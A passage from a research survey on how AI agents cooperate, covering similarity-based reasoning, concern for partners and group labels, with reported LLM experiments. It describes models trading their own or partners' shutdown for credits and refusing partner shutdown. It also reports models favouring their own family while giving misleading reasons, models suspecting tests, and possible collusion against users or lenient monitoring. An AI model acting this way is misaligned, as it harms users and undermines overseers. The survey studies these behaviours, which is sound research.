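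The evidential argument also depends on the partner's move being unknown. The essay *cooperation without kindness or strategy* describes a player that learns its clone has already cooperated. The player's choice then gives it no further evidence about the clone's move, so by the calculation above it should defect and get 3 instead of 2. (A player that values the clone's gains as its own might still cooperate.) Most remedies for mistrust give an agent more information about its partner, but learning the partner's move removes the evidential reason to cooperate.

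Meulemans and colleagues give a formal reason to expect evidential reasoning from AI agents. They analyse agents that predict their own actions along with events around them, much as language models can. If such an agent favours simple explanations, it gives extra weight to worlds that contain agents like itself, because those worlds have shorter descriptions. The paper proves that the agent's beliefs about itself and its surroundings are then always linked to some degree, but not that the link is strong enough for cooperation. Under certain conditions, the agents end up responding near-optimally to their beliefs about how alike they are, but those beliefs may be wrong.

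### How much likeness is enough

Few partners are exact copies, so Kundu and colleagues extended the argument to partners that are only partly alike. Their definition applies to symmetric games, in which all players have the same moves and payoffs. A strategy that both players follow is a similarity equilibrium if neither can raise their expected payoff by switching, given that the partner makes the same switch with probability *b* and otherwise keeps the original strategy. Setting *b* to 0, so that the partner never switches, gives an ordinary Nash equilibrium, and setting it to 1 gives the strategy that is best if everyone uses it.

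In the running dilemma, a player that switches from mutual defection to cooperation gets 2 if the partner follows and 0 if not, so it expects 2*b*, compared with 1 for staying. A player that switches from mutual cooperation to defection gets 1 if the partner follows and 3 if not, so it expects 3 − 2*b*, compared with 2 for staying. So if *b* is above 1/2, mutual defection is unstable and mutual cooperation is stable.

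The players might also choose at random. Suppose both cooperate with probability *x*, and one considers cooperating with probability *y* instead. Its partner then cooperates with probability (1 − *b*)*x* + *by*, so the player's expected payoff is

1 + 2[(1 − *b*)*x* + *by*] − *y* = 1 + 2(1 − *b*)*x* + (2*b* − 1)*y*.

If *b* is above 1/2, this rises with *y* for every value of *x*. Any player that doesn't always cooperate would gain by cooperating more, so full cooperation is the only symmetric equilibrium. If *b* is below 1/2, the only symmetric equilibrium is full defection, and if *b* is exactly 1/2, every value of *x* is an equilibrium. This result matches the evidential condition, because *b* is the difference between *j* and *k* in this model.

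The threshold is what a player gives up by cooperating divided by what its partner gains, as it was for public records in the donation game. It is 1/5 if the cooperator loses 1 and the partner gains 5. In Aumann's stag hunt, both players hunting stag is an equilibrium for every *b*, but both hunting hare stops being one only when *b* is above 7/9, because a player that hunts stag alone gives up the 7 it would get from hunting hare.

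Some games have no similarity equilibrium for certain values of *b*. One is the traveller's dilemma described earlier, where each player names a number from 2 to 5 and the lower one wins a bonus. If *b* = 0.45 and both name 2, a player that switches to 5 expects 0.45 × 5 = 2.25, so it should switch. If both name the same higher number, a player that goes one lower gains 1 when the partner stays and loses 1 when the partner follows, for an average gain of 0.1, so it should switch too. Kundu and colleagues prove that this game has no equilibrium for any *b* between 2/5 and 1/2, even if players can choose at random. Symmetric games with two players and two moves always have a similarity equilibrium.

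The definition is meant to describe how language models decide. It cannot persuade a causal theorist, who would say that the partner's possible switch is irrelevant unless the agent causes it.

### Likeness as a design choice

Principals can use the similarity between their agents without settling the philosophical dispute. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) models a game in which each principal submits a policy. Each policy receives a number that measures how different the two policies are, and uses it to choose a move.

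Suppose mutual cooperation gives each side 3, mutual defection gives each side 1, and a lone defector gets 4 while its partner gets 0. Each policy is told the gap between the two policies' thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1, and cooperates if this reported difference is no higher than its own threshold. If both principals set a threshold of 1, both policies always cooperate. If one principal lowers its threshold to 0.9, the policies differ by 0.1. Its own policy then defects 20 per cent of the time, and its partner's defects 10 per cent of the time. The principal gains 0.2 from its own policy's defections and loses 0.3 from its partner's. In the running dilemma, where cooperation benefits the partner less, the gain and the loss would both be 0.2, so the principal would have no reason to change its threshold.

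A principal's choice of threshold changes the number that the partner's policy receives, so even a causal reasoner has a reason to submit a policy that cooperates with similar ones. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, with a suitable measure of difference, a single number can support the same cooperative outcomes as full access to the partner's code. But mutual defection remains an equilibrium, because policies with thresholds of zero or less defect even against their own copies.

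Learning to cooperate this way is harder. The researchers trained two neural networks in a more complex prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of −1 each for full cooperation and −5 each for full defection. The networks took turns adjusting to each other. In 26 runs that started from random networks, they generally ended in mutual defection, with an average payoff of −5.26. In another 28 runs, each network first practised cooperating with copies of itself and defecting against random networks. Of these runs, 26 reached partial cooperation. The average payoff over all 28 was −2.77, a little more than half of the possible gain from full defection to full cooperation. The networks cooperated almost fully after the practice stage but then partly unlearned this behaviour.

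### What language models do when told they are alike

Kundu and colleagues tested whether LLM agents respond to a similarity score in a prompt. Nine models played the running dilemma as a one-shot game, with instructions to maximise their own points. The prompt stated that the partner's decision-making was, for example, 70 per cent similar to the model's own, and that the partner had the same information. The scores ran from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten, with ten samples at each step.

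When the prompt did not mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time, as in *CoopEval*. When the prompt gave a similarity score, six models went from always defecting at 0 per cent to always cooperating at 100 per cent: Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B. They reached full cooperation at scores between 60 and 80 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at a score of 80 per cent, in 70 per cent of cases, and never cooperated at higher scores. GPT-4o sometimes cooperated and sometimes defected at every score, and cooperated only slightly more as the score rose.

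The models' written reasoning mostly concerned their own payoffs and seldom the total for both players, which suggests that they were not being generous. Many treated the score as the probability that the partner would make the same choice, but they differed over what the partner would do otherwise. Some assumed that it would defect, which makes cooperating better above a score of 50 per cent, as in the similarity equilibrium. Others assumed that it would do the opposite of what they did, which makes cooperating better only above 75 per cent. In one sample at a score of 80 per cent, Claude Haiku 4.5 used the second assumption and cooperated, because it calculated an expected payoff of 1.6 from cooperating and 1.4 from defecting. In a sample at 100 per cent, it defected, arguing that two identical reasoners would both see that defecting is dominant. This is the causal position and may help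 explain why the model's cooperation collapsed at the top of the scale.

The models' responses to changed payoffs support the view that they were calculating. When the researchers raised the benefit of cooperation, which lowered the theoretical threshold to 20 or 10 per cent, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma already cooperated almost always at scores between 10 and 30 per cent. Gemini also switched more sharply from defection to cooperation when it reasoned more.

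The models also responded to changes that should have made no difference. A partner that is 20 per cent different is also 80 per cent similar, but when the prompt described differences, Gemma cooperated only at a difference of zero and Claude always defected. Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated in some cases when the prompt stated only that a score existed but was unavailable. In a three-player public goods game with the same theoretical threshold of 1/2, only Gemini cooperated at high rates from 60 per cent similarity upwards. DeepSeek and Gemma never cooperated more than 42 per cent of the time, and Claude stopped cooperating entirely.

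Training can also change a model's attitude to copies of itself. According to Kundu and colleagues, Anthropic found that more capable models tended to favour evidential reasoning more. Reinforcement learning can have the opposite effect. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* reports that Kimi called cooperation with a twin irrational in none of 20 answers before the training and in 18 of 20 afterwards. Training may therefore turn two copies from cooperators into defectors even though they remain exactly alike.

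### Scores based on tests

The scores in that experiment were arbitrary. Kundu and colleagues next told five of the models that the score came from a test both agents had taken. The tests included expert-level exam questions, problems like Newcomb's, moral dilemmas, a personality questionnaire and a survey of interests, with questions such as how much the agent would like to drive a bus. The choice of test made little difference to the models, although the researchers prompted them to think hard about the test's relevance.

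Two of the tests measured nothing about the agents, because an external process tossed a coin or rolled a die for each agent, discarded anything the agent wrote, and compared the two sequences. Gemini and Claude still cooperated because of high scores. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly recognised the scores as noise, but when the score was 100 per cent, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25 per cent of the time and Gemma about 67 per cent. People can make similar mistakes. Kundu and colleagues cite a finding that people are more helpful to strangers who share their birthday.

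The researchers then calculated real similarity scores for pairs of models, using 150 questions from each of four tests. They first counted how often the two models gave the same answer or chose the same option. They also showed one model its partner's answers, reasoning or both, and asked it how similar the partner was. The rating model did not see its own answers and did not know what the rating was for. When it saw both answers and reasoning, most ratings were high. Across the two methods, scores ranged from 62 to 99 per cent, except for agreement on the exam questions, which was much lower.

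The models then played the running dilemma with these scores. The table shows the percentage of the possible gain they achieved, on the scale used earlier for *CoopEval*. In this game, that is also the percentage of cooperative moves.

| Test | Rate of agreement | Rating from answers and reasoning | Rating from answers only | Rating from reasoning only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert exam | 2 | 62 | 41 | 57 |
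| Newcomb-like problems | 43 | 55 | 71 | 62 |
| Moral dilemmas | 73 | 73 | 67 | 70 |
| Personality | 71 | 63 | 40 | 80 |

Kundu and colleagues rank the best of these results alongside contracts in *CoopEval*, and those around 72 per cent just above mediation. This ranking is too favourable to similarity scores, because it appears to compare results from the prisoner's dilemma alone with *CoopEval*'s averages over four games, some of them harder. In the prisoner's dilemma, contracts and mediation both did slightly better than the best of the similarity-score results. Similarity scores still did much better than no mechanism, and they require no enforcement or future dealings.

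The total also doesn't show who gained. A result of 80 per cent would follow if GPT-5.4 mini always defected and the other four models always cooperated. If each model played every other model and a copy of itself equally often, GPT-5.4 mini would average 2.6 and the others 1.6. The four would still do better than under mutual defection, but each would get 0 whenever it trusted a high score in a game with GPT-5.4 mini.

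### When likeness is evidence

A score justifies cooperation only if it helps predict how the partner's choice varies with the agent's own. Agreement alone does not show this. Suppose two agents each defect 90 per cent of the time, independently of each other. They make the same move 82 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). But each cooperates 10 per cent of the time whatever the other does, so *b* is zero. An agent that mistook the agreement rate for *b* would cooperate and usually get nothing.

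Easy questions inflate agreement in the same way. The moral test included a question about a surgeon who could follow procedure or make a critical mistake, which almost any model will answer the same way. Two random sets of answers to that test would also agree about half the time. The exam instead understates similarity. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma responded to similarity scores in much the same way, but low agreement on difficult questions in mathematics, economics and computer science led models to defect against each other almost every time. A better test would present each agent with the decision itself, at several similarity scores, and compare the responses. Kundu and colleagues designed a test of this kind but did not use it to calculate the scores in the table. That test would probably have shown that GPT-5.4 mini was different.

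The evidential case for cooperating also depends on what the agent already knows about its partner. An agent that has seen the results of a thousand deals between copies of itself can estimate how often they cooperate, and its own next move will hardly change that estimate. This case is therefore strongest when the agent knows that its partner reasons as it does but does not yet know whether that reasoning leads to cooperation.

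Za, Panos and Čuhel (2026), in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, separated the effect of shared reasoning from that of shared identity. They analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven models, including some where the prompt stated whether the partner would reach the same conclusion. Models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices would match their own as with a copy whose choices would match. This may help explain why models in Long and Teplica's *The AI in the Mirror* (2025) changed their contributions to a repeated public goods game when told that they were playing against themselves. A shared model name is then useful only as a sign that two agents reason alike, and it could be a poor sign if their prompts differ.

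An agent could instead judge from a partner's behaviour whether it reasons alike. Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation*, report that language-model agents that planned ahead consistently reached stable cooperation in simple social dilemmas. The proposed explanation is that an agent infers from past behaviour that its partner is similar, then takes its own decision to cooperate as evidence that the partner will too. Kundu and colleagues note that these agents had either full records of their interactions with each other or records of how each had played against the same scripted characters. An agent with records of direct interactions may simply be reciprocating past cooperation. Cooperation based on records of play against third parties is better evidence of similarity-based reasoning, because neither agent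 has past cooperation from the other to reciprocate.

An agent's behaviour in the same kind of game is more relevant than its answers to a personality questionnaire, but a dishonest agent can fake either. If agents cooperate whenever a test score exceeds 60 per cent, an agent that knows how its partner answers the test can copy those answers and then defect. Kundu and colleagues warn that fabricated scores could be used to manipulate deployed agents. To prevent this, an independent tester would have to test both agents as deployed, with the prompts and memories they will use in the deal, and without the agents being able to tell the test from a real deal.

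Real similarity between agents can also be undesirable, as readable code can be. Kundu and colleagues warn that similar agents may collude against users or third parties, and that they may all fail in the same way.

Agents that bargain with each other may find it hard to benefit from reasoning alike, even if they are exact copies. Theories of similarity equilibrium assume a symmetric game, but a buyer decides how much to reveal about its needs while a seller decides whether to set stock aside. The buying agent would have to work out which of the seller's choices corresponds to its own before it could treat its choice as evidence of what the seller will do. Two copies with different principals might disagree about which choices correspond.

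## Shared goals and concern for the partner

In the dilemma used throughout this report, the players have mostly cared only about their own points. An agent may also want its partner to do well, for one of three reasons. The two may share a goal, so the partner's success is also progress for the agent. The agent may expect something in return, such as a later favour or a better reputation. Or it may value the partner's success for its own sake, which is called an other-regarding preference.

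A selling agent may warn a buying agent about a faulty batch of servers because both companies depend on the same data centre, because it hopes for repeat orders, or because it cares what happens to the buyer. These reasons differ in how much the agent needs to know about its partner and in when the help will stop.

### How much concern is enough

Say that an agent values each point its partner gets at *w* points of its own. In the running dilemma, the four outcomes are then worth this much to the agent:

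| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 + 2*w* | 3*w* |
| Defect | 3 | 1 + *w* |

Cooperating is better by 2*w* − 1 in both columns, because the agent gives up 1 and its partner gains 2. If the weight is above 1/2, cooperating is best whatever the partner does, and at exactly 1/2 the two moves are equally good. As with a contract, the agent no longer needs to know how likely its partner is to cooperate. But concern for the partner does not protect the agent from exploitation. With a weight of 1, it will cooperate with a partner that always defects, getting 0 points each time while the partner gets 3. The agent's principal may be unhappy with this result even if the agent is not.

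In other dilemmas, the agent's beliefs about its partner matter again. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (Hashidate, 2026) derives one threshold for partners that cooperate and another for partners that defect. Both are 1/2 in the running dilemma, but they differ in a dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each agent 3, mutual defection gives each 2, a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If the partner cooperates, cooperating lowers the agent's payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 3, so a weight of 1/3 is enough. If the partner defects, cooperating lowers the agent's payoff by 2 and raises the partner's by only 2, so the agent needs a weight of 1. For an agent with a weight of 1/2, this game is a stag hunt, and the agent should cooperate only if it thinks its partner is at least 2/3 likely to do the same.

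If every agent's weight is between 1/3 and 1, and they all know this, they will all cooperate if they all expect cooperation, and all defect if they all expect defection. Hashidate proves that both outcomes can be equilibria even when the players have correct beliefs about how much others care. Cooperation is even more fragile when players distrust their own beliefs, because they lower their estimates of how likely others are to cooperate. An agent with a weight of 1/2 that thinks its partner is 75 per cent likely to cooperate should cooperate, but it will defect if it lowers the estimate to 60 per cent to be safe.

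An agent needs less concern for each partner when one act helps several. A formula in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (2011) implies that if cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises each partner's by 2, the weight it must give to each partner's payoff falls from 1/2 with one partner to 1/8 with four.

The earnings-sharing agreements described earlier give selfish agents the same incentives. If both agents give each other a third of their earnings, each will act as if its partner's points were worth half as much as its own. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* presents this as an alternative to relying on altruism, which a self-interested agent would have no reason to adopt.

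Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, measured how much reward reinforcement learners need to share in order to cooperate. They trained seven agents to be selfish, then gradually increased the share of reward that each passed to the others. In a game about harvesting apples without exhausting the trees, the group's total reward was 295 when agents valued each other's rewards at a third of their own, and 540 when they valued them at 0.4 of their own. In a river-cleaning game, the threshold for cooperation was about 0.5. One agent in that game only cleaned, and its reward came from its share of the apples the others picked.

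### Doubt about whether goals are shared

If two agents have exactly the same goal, each values the other's points as much as its own, so *w* is 1. But an agent may only suspect that its partner shares its goal. If it thinks this has probability *s*, and the partner's points are worth nothing to it otherwise, its expected weight is *s*. It should then cooperate in the running dilemma if *s* is at least 1/2. If a partner with a different goal would use its points against the agent, each of those points counts as a loss of 1, the expected weight falls to 2*s* − 1, and *s* must be at least 3/4. An agent that relies on a common goal therefore doesn't need to predict its partner's next move, but it does need to judge what its partner wants. An agent that values its partner's success for its own sake can cooperate without first judging whether they share a goal.

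How sure an agent needs to be that its partner shares its goal also depends on what it could get by not cooperating. In *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals*, Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas (2026) trained agents in a grid where two players can earn 1 each by going to the same corner, if both want that corner, or either can earn 0.2 alone in the centre. If a partner always goes to a corner that both players want, heading there is worthwhile when the chance of a shared goal is above 20 per cent. The agents saw only a noisy cue to their partner's goals, so they could pursue a joint goal that the partner did not want or work alone when the partner would have joined in.

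The researchers' method learns which goal to choose separately from how to reach it. It earned higher rewards than three standard methods in this game and in a fruit-gathering one. Also training the agent to predict its partner's actions helped more when the agent could observe less about the partner's goals.

Language models sometimes infer a common goal that nobody has stated. *Trilemma* (2026) describes four runs in which two agents acted for principals who were each privately trying to avoid the same colleague. The agents that cooperated most were those that inferred from the other agent's moves that both principals had the same motive. Four runs with one model can only illustrate the point.

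Agents given the same goal in their prompts may not act on it. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) told groups of ten identical agents to maximise the group's total revenue. Each agent needed pieces of information that others held, and sending a piece carried no penalty. Groups running Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79 per cent of the tasks that a perfect group would have, while groups running OpenAI's o3 completed only 17 per cent.

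To find out why, the researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time. When the system answered all requests, o3 reached 95 per cent, so it could do the work. When the system made the requests and o3 answered them, it reached 15 per cent. It acted as if the others' revenue had no value. The test may overstate this unwillingness in some models, since o3-mini answered 95 per cent of requests in ordinary runs but did much worse once the system made the requests. A small bonus for sharing helped the models that withheld information. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, but the result is a reason not to treat a partner's system prompt as proof of its goals.

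### Why the motive matters

Someone who has seen an agent help only under favourable conditions cannot tell how it will behave when they change. The three motives lead to different predictions:

| Reason for helping | If the agents' goals diverge | If the choice is secret and they never meet again |
|---|---|---|
| Common goal | Stops | Continues |
| Expected return | Continues | Stops |
| Concern for the partner | Continues | Continues |

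*Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (Perrault and Wilder, 2026) is the most thorough attempt to tell these motives apart. It points out that an agent that helps a copy because they share goals should stop once their interests conflict, while one that cares about its group for the group's sake should keep helping even if their rewards are opposed. Knowing the motive would also help developers find the part of training that produced it. Researchers still dispute whether altruism, strategic reasoning or habits learned in training led OpenAI's agents to help each other in the Hugging Face security incident of July 2026.

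Perrault and Wilder set out the possible explanations in a causal diagram. An agent's action depends on its overall utility, which has a self-regarding part and an other-regarding part. The self-regarding part depends on direct benefits, such as payment, and on instrumental benefits, which include a partner's later help and the progress that a like-minded partner makes towards the agent's own goals. The agent's beliefs about its partner influence both the instrumental benefits and the other-regarding part. An agent that gives up some payment so that its partner gets more could therefore be seeking instrumental benefits or acting out of concern for the partner.

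The diagram suggests four ways to separate the routes:

1. Change something that affects only the instrumental benefits, such as whether future partners will see the choice. If the agent then behaves differently, it was at least partly seeking a return.
2. Offer the partner something that has little use beyond the partner's own satisfaction, such as tasks it prefers to do. An agent that makes sacrifices to provide this in a single encounter probably cares about the partner.
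3. Describe the partner in two ways that make it equally useful to the agent. If the agent treats the two differently, concern is part of the explanation. If it treats them alike, nothing follows, since it may care about both equally.
4. Describe the partner in two ways that make it more useful in one case than in the other. If the agent treats the two alike, instrumental motives are unlikely, unless a change in concern exactly cancels the change in usefulness. If it treats them differently, either motive could be responsible.

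Each method depends on an assumption that may be wrong, for example that two descriptions make a partner equally useful. Perrault and Wilder therefore recommend combining several methods.

### Credits, tasks and shutdown

They tried the methods on GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM 5.3 and Claude Fable 5.1 in a fictional environment where model instances earn credits by doing tasks. Each instance pays 10 credits a round for its upkeep, and the platform permanently shuts down any whose balance falls below zero. The model being tested chose between two packages, each of which fixed what it and another model would do and earn. There were four kinds of choice:

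| Choice | Package that favours the model | Package that favours the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Credits | 40*w* credits for the model | 40 credits for the partner |
| Own shutdown | 1 credit for the model, just enough to survive | 10,000 credits for the partner, and the model shuts down |
| Partner's shutdown | 100 credits for the model, and the partner shuts down | 1 credit for the partner, just enough to survive |
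| Tasks | The model gets only tasks it prefers, the partner gets none of them | The model gives up one or two, the partner gains two or four |

In the credit choice, the researchers estimated the weight in the earlier calculation by varying *w* until the model chose each package about half the time. In the task choice, both models earned the same number of credits either way. GPT-5.6 Sol preferred labelling data to tutoring, and its reasoning summaries described labelling as easier or more reliable. Claude liked a mixture of tasks, so it chose between more variety for itself and more variety for its partner.

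The prompt described the partner in one of seven ways. Two were identical except that one called the partner the model's "continuation" and the other called it a "fork". Both partners had the model's weights (the network's trained parameters) and its context, including the present choice. A third partner had the same weights but a different history. The other four had different weights. One was not described further, one had similar goals, one had similar capabilities, and one had mostly spent its spare resources on video games.

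There were also three settings. In the baseline, the partner would not learn what the model had chosen, while in the public setting, all future partners would learn it. In the third, the prompt said that the situation was a repeated evaluation used in training and that each model's reward was the average number of credits it accumulated.

### How the three models differed

GPT-5.6 Sol valued its partner's credits as highly as its own if the partner was a continuation, a fork or a model with similar goals, and less highly otherwise. It usually accepted shutdown so its continuation could receive 10,000 credits, but almost never did so for any other partner, including the fork. It was also most willing to give up preferred tasks for its continuation, and did so about half the time. Since the continuation and the fork are equally useful, Perrault and Wilder use the third method to conclude that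 GPT-5.6 Sol has some concern for partners it regards as close to itself. Its motives seemed mainly instrumental with more distant partners. When its choices were public, it gave them more credits and preferred tasks but was no more willing to shut down for them.

GPT-5.6 Sol may instead have treated its continuation as part of itself. It often let the continuation shut down in return for 100 credits, as readily as it sacrificed itself for 10,000. Someone with two bank accounts would likewise close either one if that raised the total. This would be self-interest with an unusually broad idea of the self, and it would not extend to a stranger's agent.

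GLM 5.3 also had mixed motives. It placed some value on preventing its partner's shutdown, whoever the partner was, and this hardly changed when its choices were public, which suggests concern for the partner. But it gave distant partners more credits and more preferred tasks when others could see its choices.

Claude Fable 5.1 was generous to almost every partner. It valued other models' credits as much as its own, let itself be shut down so that its partner could continue, refused to let partners be shut down, and nearly always took tasks it liked less if that improved its partner's tasks. Whether its choices were public made little difference, so Perrault and Wilder attribute most of this generosity to non-instrumental motives. The main exception was the partner that played video games, which Claude was more willing to let be shut down. One estimate for the public setting is very uncertain,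 because Claude refused to answer 43 of the 48 requests about sacrificing itself so that this partner could continue.

When the prompt described a repeated evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 became much less cooperative. Claude began to value credits for its continuation and fork above credits for other models, and became more willing to let a copy or a like-minded model shut down in exchange for credits. Perrault and Wilder interpret this as Claude trying to maximise the total earned by agents whose behaviour it could predict, a form of cooperation based on similarity. The other two models may simply have followed the prompt, which defined each model's reward as its own credits.

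If these weights carried over to the running dilemma, Claude would cooperate with almost any partner, including a defector. Similarly, Malenfant found that Claude Fable 5 kept checking facts for its teammate to its own detriment. A rival that knows this could exploit the tendency, so a principal who sends such an agent to bargain may want to limit what it can give away.

### Stated reasons and artificial settings

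Reading an agent's reasoning would be an easier way to learn its motives. Perrault and Wilder tested how well this works by having GPT-5.6 Sol label the three models' reasoning texts. They looked for mentions of reputation where public choices had changed a model's behaviour, and for mentions of disapproval where the video games had changed it. They then calculated how much of each change came from responses that mentioned the relevant motive.

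For GLM 5.3, whose full reasoning is available, such responses accounted for most of the change in most cases. However, when assigning tasks, it treated the game-playing partner differently without clearly giving the games as its reason. The researchers had only summaries of the other two models' reasoning. Claude's were informative in most cases, but GPT-5.6 Sol's sometimes left out almost all of the change. The summaries may have omitted reasons that the full reasoning included, but an outside company would face the same problem.

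The models may also have behaved as they thought a test required. In a sample of baseline responses, GLM 5.3 mentioned that the situation might be a test or simulation in 19 per cent, Claude did so in 4 per cent, and GPT-5.6 Sol almost never did. The models probably suspected a test more often than they mentioned it, because even when the prompt called the situation an evaluation, only 46 per cent of GLM 5.3's responses and 29 per cent of Claude's mentioned the possibility.

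Perrault and Wilder warn that the same models may behave differently elsewhere, because small changes in how a task is framed or in the role it suggests can change their behaviour dramatically. They offer the experiment mainly to demonstrate a method. They expect developers to train future agents to have more stable attitudes to themselves and others, which would make the agents' motives a better guide to their behaviour.

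### Apparent concern in office work

Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, looked for concern in more realistic situations. They define welfare regard as a disposition to consider, for another agent's own sake, how one's actions might benefit or harm it. Whether language models have any welfare is contested, but a model could act on such a disposition either way.

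The researchers tested five models (Kimi K3, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8) in seven settings:

- A manager could comfort a subagent after a reviewer insulted it, or complain about the reviewer.
- A coworker could give up its place in a computing queue so that another agent could make progress. Two further settings offered similar choices about software-testing capacity and purchased resources.
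- A peer could comfort or help an agent that was struggling with a proof.
- A researcher, asked to build a possibly distressing experiment on another model, could object, refuse or add safeguards.
- A monitor could intervene when one agent treated another harshly.

Averaged over all settings, Claude showed apparent concern 38 per cent of the time and the other models 27 to 32 per cent. Claude offered comfort more readily than resources, while GPT-5.5 did the opposite. Grok almost never comforted anyone but gave up its place in a queue most often. Taken together, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.5 comforted their own subagents in 43 per cent of cases but supported a struggling peer in only 14 per cent, possibly because a manager has some responsibility for its subagents.

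Some results are consistent with genuine concern. Claude always intervened in a hostile conversation when doing so left fewer than three others unreviewed, and intervened less often as that number rose. In another test, it abandoned its own task to help a peer that expressed severe distress, but not one that expressed only moderate distress. Other results suggest that the concern is shallow. Claude shared testing capacity almost every time when the prompt made it a steward responsible for all the agents, but almost never when the prompt made it responsible for its own service.

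Claude and Gemini also favoured their own model families. Claude showed concern for other Claude models 48 per cent of the time and for models from other developers 36 per cent. Grok, by contrast, treated Grok models worse than others. To test whether Claude was responding to the partner's behaviour or its name, Cassel and colleagues swapped the labels in the purchasing task. Claude shared resources with GPT-5.5 labelled as Opus 4.8 in 51 per cent of cases, and with Opus 4.8 labelled as GPT-5.5 in 15 per cent, so the name made the difference. Unlike an arbitrary team name, a real model's name could have given Claude some information about its partner.

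Claude rarely acknowledged the bias. When the partner was another Claude model, Claude admitted in about 10 per cent of transcripts that this mattered, and did not mention it in 71 per cent. In the purchasing task, Claude usually said that it shared with a partner labelled Claude because doing so was efficient, and that it did not share with others because it needed to focus on its own work.

Cassel and colleagues stress that they measured only apparent concern. A model might comfort a distressed agent because people normally do, because it dislikes text that resembles distress, or because it assumes the two of them share a goal. Under Perrault and Wilder's third method, the label swap would be evidence of real concern if a partner were equally useful under either name. Claude rated the two models as about equally capable, but it might still expect a Claude model to reason as it does and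 therefore to be more trustworthy. Its favouritism would then be partly instrumental.

Whatever Claude's motive, the effect is similar for anyone whose agent has to deal with it. A partner could get better treatment by falsely claiming to be a Claude model, unless Claude can verify the claim. A monitor that favours its own model family might overlook misconduct by other models in it. Cassel and colleagues suggest that a lender's agent might treat applicants' agents this way, in which case a customer could be offered less credit because of which company's model applied for the loan.

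## Assigned group labels

A colour or team name assigned at random, unlike a real model name, carries no information about a partner, yet people favour partners who share theirs. The social psychologist Henri Tajfel sorted people into arbitrary groups and had them choose between a member of their own group and a member of the other. *Truth or Tribe* (2026) recounts that they favoured their own group even though membership had no material consequences. Psychologists call these minimal groups and have since found the same favouritism across cultures and ages. Below, an agent's insiders are the agents that share its group label, and all others are outsiders.

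### Taste or expected return

People may simply care more about insiders. Economists have modelled this as a taste by letting the weight a person gives to a partner's payoff depend on the partner's group. In the running dilemma, cooperating requires a weight above 1/2. An agent that gives insiders a weight of 0.6 and outsiders 0.2 therefore cooperates with every insider and defects against every outsider, whatever it expects them to do.

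The other main explanation is that people expect insiders to return favours. For a selfish agent, this matters only if the game is likely to continue. In the earlier example of a repeated dilemma, the agent would cooperate only if it thought its partner was more than 25 per cent likely to reciprocate. An agent that puts this chance at 40 per cent for insiders and 20 per cent for outsiders will cooperate only with insiders, even though it cares only about itself.

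Hiding a player's own label from its partner helps show whether the player favours insiders out of taste or because it expects them to return the favour. If it expects a return, the favouritism should disappear, because the partner can't tell that it is dealing with a fellow member. A taste for insiders should be unaffected. When the psychologist Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues tried this with people playing prisoner's dilemmas, the favouritism largely disappeared, which supports the explanation based on expected return. The experiments with LLM agents described here do not repeat that test, though some show whether a taste for insiders is fixed.

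Low expectations of outsiders can also be self-fulfilling. If both groups start with the 20 per cent estimate, every deal between them opens with two defections, which gives each side real evidence that outsiders defect. Van Lange and Bergmann, in *Human cooperation is strong among individuals but fragile between groups*, propose that this happens among people, with intuitive mistrust of outsiders leading to favouritism, and each group's mistrust becoming evidence-based distrust as it experiences the other's favouritism. Relations get worse still when the groups' interests conflict and they feel threatened. Two individuals cooperate more easily because reciprocity, empathy and psychological safety come more readily to a pair.

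### What a label does when giving has a cost

Chen tried to separate the effect of a group's label from the effect of what agents had seen their groups do. Each society had eight agents running the same model, split into two groups with names such as Blue and Gold, which Chen reshuffled for every society. In each of ten rounds, every agent divided ten points between one insider and one outsider, and a log recorded what it gave and received. The agents then made one-off choices in which they could see the log, the labels or both. The experiments took about 3.3 million model calls and covered fifteen OpenAI models and, in a smaller set of tests, three Claude models.

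Chen measured favouritism as the points given to the insider minus the points given to the outsider. In the free version of the choice, the agent had to give away all ten points. Agents also couldn't keep points in any earlier minimal-group study of language models that Chen found. In the costly version, the agent could keep as many as it liked.

Whether the agent could keep points for itself changed the results more than anything else Chen varied. When it could not, twelve of the OpenAI models strongly favoured insiders if they saw only a label and no history. When it could, the typical effect of the label on these models fell from about 6 points to about 2. Changes to the wording helped to explain why. Removing the sentence that told the agent it would receive nothing either way reduced the share of splits that gave everything to one side from more than half to a quarter. When the agent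 could keep points, such splits disappeared. Chen concludes that models are more likely to act out their group membership when the choice does not affect their own points.

The table gives favouritism in points for some of the models. The third column shows how much ten rounds of history added to the favouritism caused by the label. The last two columns come from tests in which Chen wrote the history.

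| | Label only, free | Label only, costly | Added by history, costly | Script: groups favour themselves | Script: own group favours the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.2 | 1.8 | 3.8 | 6.0 | −5.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.2 | 4.4 | 5.6 | 8.2 | −8.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.6 | 2.3 | 7.8 | 9.0 | −9.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 5.6 | −6.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 4.5 | 7.2 | −5.4 |
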